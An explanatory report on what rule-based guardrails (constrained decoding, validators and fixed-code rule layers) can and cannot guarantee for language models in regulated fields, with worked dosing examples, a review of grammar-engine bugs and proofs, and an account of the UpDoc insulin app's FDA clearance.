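# What rule-based guardrails around language models can guarantee in healthcare, finance and law

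## What a guardrail is and what counts as a guarantee

A guardrail is any mechanism outside a language model that restricts, checks or replaces the model's output. Language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Hospitals, banks and law firms use them to read records, draft letters and prepare decisions. The text they produce is fluent and often right, but nothing in the way they work rules out a wrong answer. Organisations therefore add ordinary software, such as a program that forces the answer into a fixed form or a check that stops any prescription above a set limit. Vendors often describe the result as a "guarantee", which sometimes means a mathematical proof and sometimes a good score on a test.

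### How a language model produces text

A language model produces one token at a time. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark, and each model has a fixed vocabulary of tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens. At every step the model takes the whole text so far (instructions, question, any supplied documents and the part of the answer already written) and computes a score for each token in the vocabulary. A token *i* with score *z<sub>i</sub>* then gets a probability of exp(*z<sub>i</sub>*/*T*) divided by the sum of the same expression over all tokens, where *T* is a setting called the temperature. Software called the decoder picks one token and appends it to the text, and the calculation starts again.

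In *The Token Not Taken*, Hydari and Iqbal (2026) give a toy example of a customer-service system with four possible next tokens: look up the order, escalate the case, ask for clarification, or deny the request. Their scores are 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0, which at temperature 1 give probabilities of about 64%, 20%, 14% and 2%. A decoder that samples from these probabilities will deny the request about one time in fifty, even when the customer and message are the same. At temperature 2, with the same scores, the chance of a denial rises to about 8%. Because each chosen token becomes part of the input for the next step, one unlikely draw can change everything after it.

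At temperature zero the decoder always takes the top-scoring token, but answers usually still aren't repeatable. Computers round the numbers they add, so the order of addition can change the result. For example, (0.1 + 10<sup>20</sup>) − 10<sup>20</sup> gives 0, while 0.1 + (10<sup>20</sup> − 10<sup>20</sup>) gives 0.1. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traced most of the variation to server load. A server processes several users' requests together, the size of that batch affects the order in which the chips add, and a tiny difference can change which of two closely scored tokens comes out on top. The company's researchers sent one request 1,000 times to a large open model and got 80 different answers, according to a blog post, *The hidden math bug that makes AI unpredictable*. The answers were identical for the first 102 tokens and then diverged.

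Engineers can remove this source of variation, but doing so can slow the system down. In one test in *LLM-42* (2026), making a single request out of eleven repeatable cut the output speed of the whole batch by 56%. *LLM-42* suggests that this slowdown may be why operators mostly reserve the technique for debugging. Repeatability also does not ensure that an answer is correct, since a model can give the same wrong dose every time.

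In medicine, lending and law, people are held responsible for individual cases. A clinic that gives a patient ten times the right dose cannot excuse the error by pointing to its good average. Two loan applicants with identical finances can get different decisions, and an auditor who reruns the request may not reproduce either one. A lawyer answers to the court for every citation in a filing, including any that are fabricated. *Position* (Kong, Zhang and Liu, 2026) distinguishes accuracy, which is a property of a whole collection of outputs, from certification, which is a property of a single output. Even 99.9% accuracy therefore does not establish whether a particular answer is correct.

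*A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Cossio, 2025) also gives a theoretical argument for safeguards outside the model. It relays a proof that every computable language model errs infinitely often on some question-and-answer function, and concludes that models should not make safety-critical decisions without external aids or human control. The conclusion is sensible, but the proof supports it only weakly because it uses a function constructed specifically to contradict the model. It can't be used to estimate how often a model will give a hospital wrong answers about drug doses.

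### Four places to put a rule

Suppose a nurse asks a hospital's AI assistant how much of a drug to give a child. Rules can apply at four points between the question and the answer the nurse receives.

Retrieval grounding acts before the model writes anything. Software searches a chosen collection, such as the hospital's approved drug guide, and adds the passages it finds to the model's input, with an instruction to answer from them. This does not guarantee that the model will use the passages correctly.

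At each step of generation, after the model scores the possible next tokens and before the decoder chooses one, constrained decoding blocks every token that could not lead to an output of the required form. The nurse's system therefore gets a record with a drug name and a number in the expected fields instead of a paragraph.

A validator checks the finished answer before the nurse sees it, then passes, blocks or repairs it. It can be a few lines of code that look for a missing field, or a second trained model that judges whether the advice seems harmful. The code can do its narrow check without error, but the second model makes some errors of its own.

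A rule layer uses fixed code, rather than the language model, to make the regulated decision. For example, the code computes a drug dose or rejects one that breaks a limit. The model may still turn a nurse's sentence into the structured facts the code needs, a step called extraction, and it may put the code's result into words.

### Specification, soundness and completeness

A guardrail can only enforce a specification, which is a precise statement, written in code, grammar or logic, of what an output must satisfy. For example, "the number in the dose field is no greater than the number in the maximum field" is a specification, but "the advice must be safe" is too vague to be one.

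A guardrail is sound if everything it lets through satisfies the specification, and complete if everything that satisfies the specification can get through. Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) use "permissive" for complete. They note in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* that either property is trivial to achieve on its own, since a guard that blocks every output is sound and one that passes every output is complete. A claim of soundness therefore means little unless we know how much the guardrail blocks. Blocking can also cause harm, for example when the blocked order is for medicine the patient needed.

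Amer and colleagues prove that if a model can produce any finite string, a guardrail program that is both sound and complete exists exactly when the specification is decidable, meaning that some algorithm can always determine in finite time whether an output breaks it. A list of banned phrases is decidable, but "no false statements of arithmetic" and "no computer program that would do something harmful when run" are not. For an undecidable specification, every sound guardrail also blocks infinitely many outputs it should have passed.

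This theorem counts strings and sets no minimum on how often errors happen in ordinary use. Capping output length makes an exact guard possible in principle, though perhaps nobody knows how to build one. In practice, the theorem helps in deciding what to promise. Amer and colleagues recommend writing a ban defined by meaning or effect as a tolerated error rate, under a stated pattern of use and a stated adversary. Where the harm lies in a specific action, such as placing an order or sending a payment, code that monitors every action and can block any of them can enforce the ban exactly.

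### Proved, bounded, measured

A formal guarantee is a property proved to hold for every output, given stated assumptions. The proof can be very short. For example, Kong and colleagues describe systems in which every output that reaches the user has either passed a sound checker or come from a sound solver, so no delivered output can break the rule being enforced, however bad the model is.

Other proofs are long, and people make mistakes in them. Bhat, Dandu and colleagues (2026), in *Machine-Checked Grammar-Constrained Decoding*, rebuilt the correctness argument for one constrained-decoding algorithm in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. They found that the published construction could let the output end halfway through an element. They also had to state an assumption about whitespace that the original left implicit and that formats such as Python and YAML may not meet.

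A measured rate is an error rate observed on a test set, with no bound attached. It can change sharply when the inputs change. Kong and colleagues give the example of SATNet, a neural network that solves Sudoku puzzles. It scored 98.3% on puzzles with 31 to 42 digits filled in at the start, but under the same rules it scored only 3.2% on puzzles with 17 to 34 digits filled in.

A statistical guarantee is stronger than a measured rate and weaker than a proof. It bounds how often errors occur, at a stated probability, if future cases resemble the test cases. A bound computed from SATNet's easier puzzles, for example, would not have applied to the harder ones.

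### Four questions for any claim

To assess a claimed guarantee, a reader can ask what property it covers, for which inputs, under what assumptions, and who checked those assumptions. Three invented claims show how much the answers vary.

*"The output is always valid JSON."* JSON is a standard text format for passing data between programs, and a schema lists the fields a JSON record must have and their types. The property guaranteed here is only the output's form. A real product's documentation gives the inputs and assumptions. Anthropic's *Structured outputs* promises "always valid" output through constrained decoding, but also lists exceptions. If the model refuses a request on safety grounds, the refusal takes precedence over the schema. If the answer hits its length limit, it may stop in the middle of a record. A value from a fixed list may come back with different capitalisation and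 no error message. So the claim holds for completed, unrefused answers, if "matches the schema" is read as ignoring differences in capitalisation. The vendor checked the assumptions, but the customer can also test every output on arrival with a few lines of code.

The claim "The dose never exceeds the doctor's maximum" can be a formal guarantee, because a program can always check that one stored number is no larger than another. If the system uses Anthropic's feature, the comparison needs its own code, since that feature does not support numerical limits in a schema. The guarantee covers only orders that pass through the comparison, so it does not cover a dose that the nurse reads in the model's free-text explanation. It also does not rule out a dose that is too low or the wrong drug. It assumes that the doctor's maximum is in the system, for this patient, in the same units, and per dose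 if the order is per dose. A programmer can verify the comparison in an afternoon, but somebody with access to the wards and the records has to verify the rest, and the claim alone does not show whether anybody has.

*"The answer is 99% accurate."* This is a measured rate, and it leaves all four questions open. Accuracy depends on how answers are graded. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) had 21 models extract facts into JSON and counted "United States" as wrong where the reference answer was "American". A different grader might well have accepted it. The choice of inputs can matter even more. In the same benchmark, the best score for exactly correct values was 83.0% on ordinary text, 67.2% on text from scanned documents and 23.7% on meeting transcripts.

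The 99% figure also holds only if the system in use is the one that was tested. A study cited in *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) found that benchmark scores moved by up to 16.6 points when only the software serving the model changed. Sample size matters too, because a system that errs 4% of the time will still get 99 or more right on a 100-question test about one time in eleven. The seller often does the testing. Singh and colleagues, for example, work at a company whose own model is in their ranking, though it came sixth, which somewhat eases the concern that they favored it.

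### Obeying the rule and being right

A claim can pass all four questions and the system's answer can still be wrong, because soundness ensures only that the output meets the specification. The specification may not reflect what the patient, borrower or client needed, and the system's inputs may be inaccurate.

In *When JSON Is Not Enough*, Li (2026) used restaurant orders to measure the gap between matching a schema and being correct. Li gave four open models 300 invented customer requests and compared each resulting order with a hand-coded correct answer. With the format forced, every output from every model matched the schema, but the strongest model got 81.3% of the orders entirely right and the weakest 2.0%. Forcing the format made no detectable difference to the strongest model's correctness, which was 83.0% without it. One customer wrote that they were allergic to peanuts and asked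 for satay noodles, and the weakest model returned an order for satay noodles that matched the schema. Better models will make fewer such mistakes, but the schema would not catch the ones they make, because it has no rule connecting allergies to dishes.

A correct rule can also produce a wrong answer if its input is wrong. Kong and colleagues describe NeurASP, a system in which a neural network reads the digits from images of a Sudoku puzzle and a logic program fills in the grid. Its solutions satisfy the rules of Sudoku 100% of the time, given the digits the network reported. If the network misreads a digit, the logic program may return a valid solution to a different puzzle. A rule layer that computes doses has the same weakness. If extraction records 40 kilograms for a child who weighs 40 pounds, the code will correctly compute a dose for someone more than twice the child's weight.

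## Forcing the output into a fixed format

In constrained decoding, a program called a checker selects which tokens to block before the decoder chooses the next one. The model does not change. An early paper on the method, *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023), noted that the method needs the model's full list of token probabilities, which services such as OpenAI's did not give their customers. Vendors have since built the method into their services, so a hospital or bank that rents a model can usually use constrained decoding but cannot inspect the checker.

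### From a schema to a mask

The specification is a grammar, or a JSON schema that software translates into one. A grammar is a finite set of rules that determines which strings are well formed. For example, the rule "a sum is a number, or a number followed by a plus sign and another sum" accepts 1+2, 1+2+3 and infinitely many other strings, but not 1+.

Call the set of accepted strings *L*, the model's vocabulary *V* and the text so far *x*. Li, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification*, define the set of allowed next tokens as

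*c*(*x*) = { *v* ∈ *V* : *xvy* ∈ *L* for some string *y* }.

A token *v* is allowed after the text so far, *x*, if at least one continuation *y* would then make the output complete and well-formed. For example, if a field permits only "mg" and "mcg" and the model has written *m*, the tokens *g*, *c* and *cg* are allowed but *l* is not. A special end-of-output token is allowed only when *x* is already complete.

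The checker then masks the other tokens by setting their probabilities to zero, and renormalises by scaling up the remaining probabilities until they add up to 1. If the model gave an allowed token *v* the probability *p*(*v*), its new probability is *p*(*v*) divided by the sum of *p*(*u*) over all allowed tokens *u*. The decoder picks from this new distribution.

Most of the difficulty lies in computing *c*(*x*) fast enough. A program called the lexer groups characters into grammar symbols, such as a number, a comma or the word `true`, and a parser then tests those symbols against the grammar. The model's tokens do not always match these symbols. A token may hold the whole word `true`, only the fragment `tru`, or two symbols, such as a closing brace and a closing bracket. After the text `1`, the lexer cannot yet determine whether the number has ended, because the next token might be `2`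 (making `12`) or a plus sign. The checker also has to track which parentheses are open, using a list called a stack, because a closing parenthesis is invalid after `1` but valid after `(1`.

Checking every token in turn is slow because Llama 3 has about 128,000 tokens and Gemma 3 about 262,000. In *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding*, Park, Zhou and D'Antoni (2025) found that Outlines, an engine that tests tokens during generation, took between 3 and 15 seconds per token with grammars for programming languages. Other engines do most of the checks in advance and store the results in tables, but shortcuts used to build those tables have caused errors.

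### What the engines get wrong, and one that has a proof

Park and colleagues ran existing engines on simplified grammars for the programming languages Go, Java and Python. XGrammar, a widely used engine, failed to compile the Java grammar and either crashed or looped forever on the other two. SynCode blocked a valid token in the Go tests, which is a failure of completeness. Li and colleagues report that SynCode also fails on soundness. It lets some invalid tokens through because, to save time, it considers only the first two grammar symbols that a token can produce. *GrammarRL* (Tuccio, Furnari and colleagues, 2026) nevertheless lists SynCode as sound and complete, so a buyer should not rely on that label alone.

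These tests are limited evidence. Park and colleagues were comparing their own tool with its rivals, the engines may have improved in the almost two years since, and a grammar for Java is far larger than a schema for a prescription. Still, the faults show that well-regarded engines can fail at the boundary between tokens and grammar symbols.

Park and colleagues' own tool, GreatGramma, precomputes which sequences of grammar symbols each token could lead to from each state of the lexer. It sorts these sequences into those the parser will always accept at that point, those it will never accept, and those whose acceptance depends on the contents of the parser's stack. Only the last group needs testing during generation, which cut the delay to between 5 and 32 milliseconds per token.

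This is the algorithm that Bhat and colleagues formalised in Lean. Their theorem covers any text that can still lead to a valid output. After such a text, the checker allows a token exactly when some continuation would complete the output, and allows the end-of-output token exactly when the output is already complete. The theorem rests on four groups of assumptions:

- Every single character is also a token in the vocabulary, and no token is empty.
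- The lexer recognises no empty symbol, and it has no dead ends, meaning states from which it could never complete a symbol.
- The parser has no dead ends either.
- Some whitespace character, such as a newline, always ends the symbol before it, and the parser ignores it.

The checker looks only one symbol beyond the current token and relies on the whitespace assumption to ensure that later symbols can also follow. Without a separator, the numbers 1 and 2 would merge into 12, but whitespace between symbols lets the lexer accept them in any order. Li and colleagues, whose faster engine reuses GreatGramma's treatment of the lexer, rely on a similar simplification and call it a common assumption. Someone adopting such an engine would want to check whether it holds for their own grammar.

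The proof exposed a bug in how the checker handles the end of the output. For example, a grammar symbol might consist of any number of *ab* pairs followed by the letter *a*, so that *a*, *aba* and *ababa* are valid. After reading *ab*, the published lexer returned to its starting state. The checker lets output end in that state on the assumption that no symbol is half-written there, so it wrongly accepted *ab* as finished. Bhat and colleagues fixed this by giving the lexer a separate starting state to which it never returns in the middle of a symbol.

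The proof does not cover everything in a production system. It applies to a checker written in Lean, not to the Python tool whose delays Park and colleagues measured. One part of the Lean checker takes exponential time because Bhat and colleagues chose clarity over speed. The proof also takes the lexer and parser as given, so it does not rule out mistakes in translating a schema into them. Each new grammar needs its own proof that the assumptions hold, and Bhat and colleagues supply one for a simplified form of JSON.

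To their knowledge, theirs is the first machine-checked proof of its kind, and none seems to exist for the engines that companies run, such as XGrammar, Outlines and Guidance, or for the vendors' closed services. *Weave of Formal Thought* (Bouayad, 2026) presents a decoder that handles harder languages, including Python, where indentation affects meaning. Bouayad argues that the decoder is sound and complete, but without a machine-checked proof, and writes that the established engines only approximate the mask and are therefore not complete. A customer can catch malformed output with an independent parser, but a wrongly blocked token is harder to notice because the record still parses and the model seems to have produced another value on its own.

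### Cut-off answers and refusals

Even with a perfect checker, the theorem guarantees only that the output *can* always be completed. The model may still reach the length limit before it finishes the record.

In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) report how often this kind of gap appears in practice. Across six open models, constrained decoding raised the share of outputs in the required format from 55.7% to 92.2%. For LaTeX, a typesetting format, the share reached only 81.4%. They don't report why outputs still failed, but possible causes include answers that hit the length limit and faults in the engine or the grammars.

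A truncated record can do more damage than a missing one. If the receiving software adds the closing brackets, a list of eleven allergies may arrive as a correctly formatted list of four. The safe response is to reject any output that did not end with the end-of-output token and ask again with a higher length limit.

Refusals fall outside the theorem for another reason. When a vendor lets a safety refusal override the schema, as Anthropic's documentation describes, the constrained process does not produce the text, so the application needs a separate way to handle it. Forcing the refusal into the schema would be worse, because the model would have to fill in the fields of a request it would otherwise have declined.

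### When the schema forces a guess

Suppose a doctor's note reads "levothyroxine 50 daily" with no unit, and a schema requires a unit field containing either "mg" or "mcg". Suppose also, for simplicity, that each value is one token, and that the model gives "unknown" a probability of 0.70, "mcg" 0.20 and "mg" 0.10. Masking removes "unknown", and renormalising raises "mcg" to 0.20/0.30, or two thirds, and "mg" to 0.10/0.30, or one third.

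One record in three will now contain a dose a thousand times larger than the dose in the other two. Every record matches the schema, and none shows that the model put most of its probability on not knowing. Always taking the most probable permitted token is still guessing, even though it gives "mcg" every time and that happens to be the usual unit for this drug.

Adding "unknown" to the permitted values fixes this. It preserves the model's 70%, and the program that receives the record can stop and ask the doctor. The same applies to any field where the source may omit the answer or contradict itself, such as a borrower's income or the date a contract ended. The instructions to the model should also mention the option, because a permitted value that the model rarely produces will not help much.

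A second safeguard is to log the sum by which the checker divides, here 0.30. Tuccio and colleagues note that renormalising can make a sequence look likely even when the model originally gave it a low probability, so they score outputs with the original probabilities. A system could likewise send a record to a person whenever the permitted values had little of the original probability. This signal is imperfect, because a model that usually writes "micrograms" will give "mcg" a low probability even when it gives other units almost no probability.

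### How masking shifts the odds

Masking can also distort the choice between valid answers, because the checker tests only whether a valid ending exists, without accounting for how probable that ending is.

For example, a record for a patient with rheumatoid arthritis might have to name a drug from the hospital's approved list. The model's most likely answer is hydroxychloroquine, which is not on the list, so the model gives the token *hydroxy* a probability of 0.9. The only listed drug that begins this way is hydroxyzine, an antihistamine, and the model would complete that name with a probability of only 0.01. The model gives a probability of 0.1 to the first token of methotrexate, a standard treatment that is on the list. After that token, it completes a valid name with a probability of 0.9.

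Both tokens can lead to a valid output, so the checker masks neither, and the decoder picks A 90% of the time. The only valid way to finish after A is hydroxyzine, so the decoder outputs hydroxyzine 90% of the time. If we instead let the model write freely and kept only the valid answers, it would write hydroxyzine with probability 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 and methotrexate with probability 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. Hydroxyzine would then make up 0.009/0.099, or about 9%, of the valid answers.

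*Future Validity is the Missing Statistic* (2026) gives formal definitions of the two distributions involved. One renormalises at each step, which is what the engines do. The other takes the model's distribution over complete outputs and restricts it to the valid ones. To sample from the second, the decoder would have to weight each token by *h*(*v*), the probability that the model, writing freely, would finish validly after *v*:

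share of *v* = *p*(*v*) *h*(*v*) / Σ<sub>*u*</sub> *p*(*u*) *h*(*u*).

*Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) links this correction to the h-transform, a standard method in probability theory for conditioning on rare events. Computing *h* exactly requires adding up the probabilities of all valid endings, which is usually impractical.

The distortion occurs even when a model assigns every string the same probability. *The Parser Already Knows* (2026) gives the example of strings of five binary digits in which a string that starts with 0 may contain only zeros. That leaves 17 valid strings: 00000 and the 16 that start with 1. The model should produce each of them with probability 1/17. Under masking, it produces 00000 half the time, because half of its outputs start with 0 and the mask then allows only zeros.

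The simplest exact remedy is to generate freely and discard invalid answers until a valid one appears. In the drug example this would take about ten attempts on average. Methods that need less computation generate several candidates and reweight them, or estimate *h* during generation. Tuccio and colleagues tested such methods on a small Llama model, using roughly ten times the computation of an ordinary answer. One method also scored candidates by how well the model could reconstruct the input from them. It raised the score for sorting scientific abstracts into fields from about 39 to 44 out of 100, and the score for finding names in text from 43 to 51. For translation into a written notation for sign language, the score fell from 34 to 30.

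Tuccio and colleagues' own method, GrammarRL, moves the extra computation to training. The model produces candidates under the grammar, and a frozen copy of the model, running without the mask, scores each one on how probable it is given the input and how well the input can be recovered from it. Reinforcement learning then makes the high-scoring candidates more likely. Across the three tasks and three model sizes, GrammarRL improved on plain constrained decoding by an average of 9.8 points. Beam search, an older technique that keeps several partial answers as it generates and returns the most probable one, still did better at finding names with the largest model, scoring 86 against GrammarRL's 79. GrammarRL must also be retrained whenever the grammar changes, which is inconvenient for an organisation that often revises its forms.

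None of these corrections can produce an answer that the format excludes. In the drug example, the valid outputs together had less than 10% of the model's probability. A perfectly corrected decoder would name methotrexate about 91% of the time, even though the model's actual answer was a drug that the hospital does not list. A pharmacist might well want to know that the drug was unlisted, which a "not on the list" option would show.

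### Whether a forced format makes answers worse

Researchers have argued since 2024 about whether requiring structured output makes language models less accurate. *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models* (2026) recounts that Tam and colleagues reported lower accuracy on reasoning tasks, and that Kurt blamed their prompts and the way they extracted the answers. Both may have been partly right. When Lee and colleagues graded mathematics answers with a fixed program, structured formats appeared to lower accuracy by 10.1 percentage points. The program missed some correct answers buried in markup, and the drop was 6.6 points when a language model did the grading.

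Lee and colleagues also tested whether models do worse because the prompt asks for a format or because masking interferes with their choices. They gave ten models problems in mathematics, science and logic, in four formats, with and without masking. For the six open models, most of the loss came from asking for a format. Their accuracy averaged 61.5% in free text, 57.3% when the prompt asked for a format, and 55.7% when masking also enforced it.

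The loss is larger than these averages for mathematics in JSON, the format that businesses use most. In Lee and colleagues' results for the six models, mathematics scores in JSON fell by an average of about 7 points from the request alone and about 11 with masking. The mathematics score of one commercial model, GPT-5.4 nano, fell by 59 points when masking enforced XML, another structured format, while JSON did no harm. In XML, the model filled the field with phrases such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints" instead of an answer. Lee and colleagues suspect that OpenAI had trained it for structured output only in JSON.

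Apart from such cases, the newer commercial models Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano all scored about as well with a format request as without one, or better. *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) likewise finds that a prompting technique can be harmless for strong models and very harmful for weak ones, and cites a causal analysis that found no effect of format in 43 of 48 scenarios. The problem is probably most serious for organisations that run small models on their own machines, for instance to keep patient records in-house. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) argues that producing the schema can use up a material part of the capacity of models with fewer than 3 billion parameters, and that the main danger is a wrong answer in a record that fits the schema.

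The most effective remedy is to let the model reason before the constrained part begins. Lee and colleagues tried this in two ways. In the first, the model answered in free text and a second call converted the answer to the required format. This improved accuracy significantly in 42 of 72 comparisons and worsened it in 2. In the second, the model used a hidden scratchpad before writing the formatted answer, which improved accuracy in 43 comparisons and worsened it in 11. The formats in these tests already had a "reasoning" field ahead of the "answer" field, so adding one is not an adequate substitute. Structured answers were usually shorter than free-text ones, by a median of 162 tokens, so the format may have cut the reasoning short.

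The two-call method roughly doubles the number of tokens, and the conversion can introduce copying errors. The method may not be worth using for a task that needs little reasoning, such as reading a date off a form. Lee and colleagues expect smaller losses on simple extraction but did not test this.

### Constraining meaning as well as form

The usual kind of grammar, a context-free grammar, can require a program to have matching brackets, but it cannot prevent the program from adding a number to a name. *ChopChop* (Nagy, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) extends constrained decoding to rules about meaning. In the paper's example, the model must write a sum of odd numbers whose total is even. Suppose it has written 1+2 so far. A plus sign would be grammatical, but it would fix 2 as one of the numbers, and 2 is even, so ChopChop blocks it. Another 2 is acceptable because the number could still grow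 into 221, and 1+221 satisfies both rules.

To decide this, ChopChop builds a compact description of all the programs that could begin with the current text. User-written functions called pruners remove the programs that break a rule, and if none are left, ChopChop rejects the token. Nagy and colleagues used the method to make models write programs equivalent to a reference program and to make them follow the type rules of a subset of TypeScript. Models succeeded more often with ChopChop than without constraints or with grammar constraints alone.

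The guarantee is weaker here than for grammars in one respect. Even when a program can test any finished output against a rule without error, there may be no program that can tell, for every unfinished output, whether a valid ending exists. For type safety, Nagy and colleagues cite a proof that no step-by-step checker can be both sound and complete. Their checker is complete, so it never blocks a partial program that could be finished correctly, but it may allow one that can't. ChopChop tests the finished program before returning it, which keeps the system sound overall but means it may sometimes return nothing.

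In principle, a hospital could use the same approach to enforce a rule such as "the dose must not exceed the maximum", but this can hide errors. Suppose the maximum is 60 and the model, misreading the note, starts to write 500. The checker blocks the second zero, and the record contains a dose of 50, which is within the limit but has no basis in the note. If the model had been free to write 500, a check against the maximum afterwards would have stopped the order, and a pharmacist would have reviewed it. Constraints during generation suit rules about form, where a small deviation is only a nuisance. When a violation is a sign that something has gone wrong, it is safer to let the model make the error and catch it afterwards.

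## Having fixed code make or veto the regulated decision

In the strictest kind of rule layer, the language model only converses and extracts facts. Suppose a patient says, "I was 162 this morning and took my 40 units last night." The model records a glucose reading of 162 and an insulin dose of 40. Code that programmers have written and tested then applies the doctor's plan to that record and returns the next dose.

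A weaker arrangement gives the code only a veto. The model proposes an action, such as renewing a prescription, and the code checks that the prescription exists and that the dose is within the allowed limit. This stops forbidden actions, but the model can still choose badly among the permitted ones.

### What holds whatever the model says

Suppose a model extracts facts about a patient and fixed code computes a dose from them. If the code releases a dose only when it is at or below the doctor's maximum, the cap holds whatever facts the model extracts, even if it misrecords what the patient said, invents a reading or follows a malicious instruction.

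A required approval works the same way. The code looks for the doctor's signature in the records system, so a claim in the conversation that the doctor has agreed has no effect. Both guarantees fail if the model can change data the code relies on, such as *M* or the approval record, or send an order without going through the code.

The dose may still be wrong for the patient. If the true facts are *x*\*, the code computes the dose the doctor intended only when *f*(*x*) = *f*(*x*\*). Testing *f* cannot establish that the model passed *x*\* to the code, or that the model's reply repeats the computed number correctly. Vendors often call such code "deterministic", which means only that the same input always gives the same result.

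### An insulin app and its clearance

UpDoc is a prescription app that adjusts insulin doses for adults with type 2 diabetes. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared it on 23 December 2025 through the 510(k) route, in which a manufacturer shows that a new device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. According to the FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary*, UpDoc consists of a web portal for the doctor, a phone app for the patient, and a cloud application. The cloud application is split into a Conversation Service, called the UpDoc Agent, and a separate Clinical Service.

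The doctor uses the portal to choose the insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the glucose target and the rule for adjusting the dose. The doctor also sets what should happen when glucose is too low or too high, or when the patient reports certain symptoms. Patients report their glucose, meals, symptoms and insulin use by voice, chat or typing into the app, and a glucose meter or sensor can send readings directly. The cloud application then computes the dose. According to the company's own summary, which accompanies the FDA's clearance letter (2025), the instructions depend "solely" on the protocol the doctor defined.

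That protocol also limits how fast the dose can change. Each adjustment can raise or lower the dose by at most 20% by default, though the doctor can change that limit, according to a copy of the company's summary on the website of Innolitics, a regulatory consultancy. Increases can come every 3 to 10 days, depending on the insulin, and decreases can come daily, but repeated decreases trigger a review by the doctor.

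UpDoc's manufacturer compared it with d-Nav, an older app that also calculates the next insulin dose from glucose readings and a doctor's prescription. The FDA accepted that the two have the same intended use. UpDoc supports 14 insulin products to d-Nav's 11, takes symptoms into account, and accepts data by voice and chat, whereas d-Nav patients use a keypad or a connected meter. Separating conversation from calculation probably helped, because it let the company present UpDoc as a dose calculator like d-Nav. DHInsights' *With UpDoc clearance, FDA sets path for care augmented by AI* (2026) cites a law firm's similar view that keeping the interface separate from the decision engine makes validation easier.

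The company did no clinical testing of UpDoc for the submission. It submitted usability studies with patients and clinicians, software tests, a risk analysis and cybersecurity documents. The FDA concluded that users could operate the app without errors that would compromise safety, but its summary gives no error rates.

The FDA also authorised a change plan, which lets the company make certain modifications without a new submission. Every modification must keep the insulin dosing logic deterministic and leave the core clinical decision-making unchanged. All software tests must pass, and imported data must match manually entered values exactly, with no unit conversion errors.

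Under the plan, the company can still raise the maximum dose doctors can configure, change how many glucose readings go into an average, redefine the symptoms the system recognises, and add languages such as Spanish and Mandarin. So the dosing code will remain deterministic, but the numbers in it can change. A hospital that has tested one version would want to repeat its tests after each update, particularly for patients who speak a newly added language.

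### Whether the FDA cleared a language model

The decision summary contains neither the name of a language model nor a figure for how accurately the Agent extracts facts. In June 2026, however, UpDoc (2026) announced that it had obtained clearance for the first medical software to use patient-facing large language models. Three months later, a spokesperson for the Department of Health and Human Services, the FDA's parent department, told MedTech Dive in a written statement that the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component, but none yet enabled by generative AI, the category that includes language models. This is hard to reconcile with UpDoc's announcement. The MedTech Dive article also quotes UpDoc's chief executive, Sharif Vakili, on the FDA's plans for generative AI, but does not mention his product's clearance.

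Both statements could be true. The department may call a device "generative" only if the generative part performs the regulated function, and Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference*, a law firm's newsletter, describes UpDoc as a locked dosing algorithm with a language model handling the conversation. Or the language model may have been outside what the FDA reviewed. Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026) notes that the trade press reported in 2024 that UpDoc used GPT-4 and Google's MedLM, but that the FDA's public record identifies no such model. The consultancy published its analysis on the day of the announcement and could not tell whether the company meant the December clearance or a newer one.

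The public documents don't show which of these readings is correct, but under any of them, a hospital should not treat the clearance as evidence that the FDA measured how well a language model understands patients.

### The Stanford trial

UpDoc's announcement also mentions a "landmark clinical trial" that its founders led at Stanford (NCT05081011). For eight weeks, patients with type 2 diabetes either adjusted their insulin at home with a voice assistant or received usual care. *Use of Voice-Based Conversational Artificial Intelligence for Basal Insulin Prescription Management* (Nayak, Vakili and colleagues, 2023) reports the results for 32 adults, 16 in each group. In the voice assistant group, a clinician chose each patient's starting dose, glucose target and adjustment rules. The patient then spent about two minutes a day telling an Amazon smart speaker their recent glucose readings and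 insulin use, and the speaker told them what dose to take.

Half of the patients with the assistant reached their optimal dose within 15 days, while fewer than half of the usual-care group reached it in the full eight weeks. At the end of the eight weeks, 13 of the 16 patients with the assistant had their glucose under control, compared with 4 of the 16 in usual care. Average fasting glucose fell by 45.9 mg/dL with the assistant and rose by 23.0 mg/dL without it. Mild low blood sugar was about equally common, with 11 episodes in the assistant group and 10 in usual care, and nobody had a severe episode.

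No language model set these doses. The assistant ran on Amazon's Alexa platform, and Nayak and colleagues describe it as "rules based and deterministic". They mention large language models only as a recent advance that could make later products more engaging. Vakili, who helped run the trial, says in Healthcare Innovation's *Is Chronic Care Management Ready for Clinical AI Agents?* that the assistant was a research system and "wasn't UpDoc at that time".

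The trial is therefore decent evidence for frequent, rule-based dose adjustment. The assistant changed each patient's dose 7.3 times on average, compared with 1.6 times in usual care, and that alone could account for most of the benefit. The trial did not compare the assistant with the same rules operated by keypad, so it cannot isolate the effect of voice. It was also small and relied mostly on what patients reported, and glucose worsened in the usual-care group, which may have made the assistant look better than it was. The trial does not show how accurately a modern language model would extract the facts.

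### How small extraction errors add up

Suppose each dosing decision depends on five facts: the glucose reading, the last insulin dose, when the patient took it, what the patient ate, and any symptoms. If the model extracts each fact correctly 99% of the time, and the errors are independent, the chance that all five are right is 0.99<sup>5</sup>, or about 95.1%. About 4.9% of decisions will have at least one wrong input. In general, with *n* facts and an error rate of *e* for each, the share of decisions affected is

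1 − (1 − *e*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

A patient who checks in daily for 30 days would have a 78% chance of at least one check-in with a wrong input. To limit wrong inputs to one decision in a thousand, the model would need to extract each fact correctly about 99.98% of the time.

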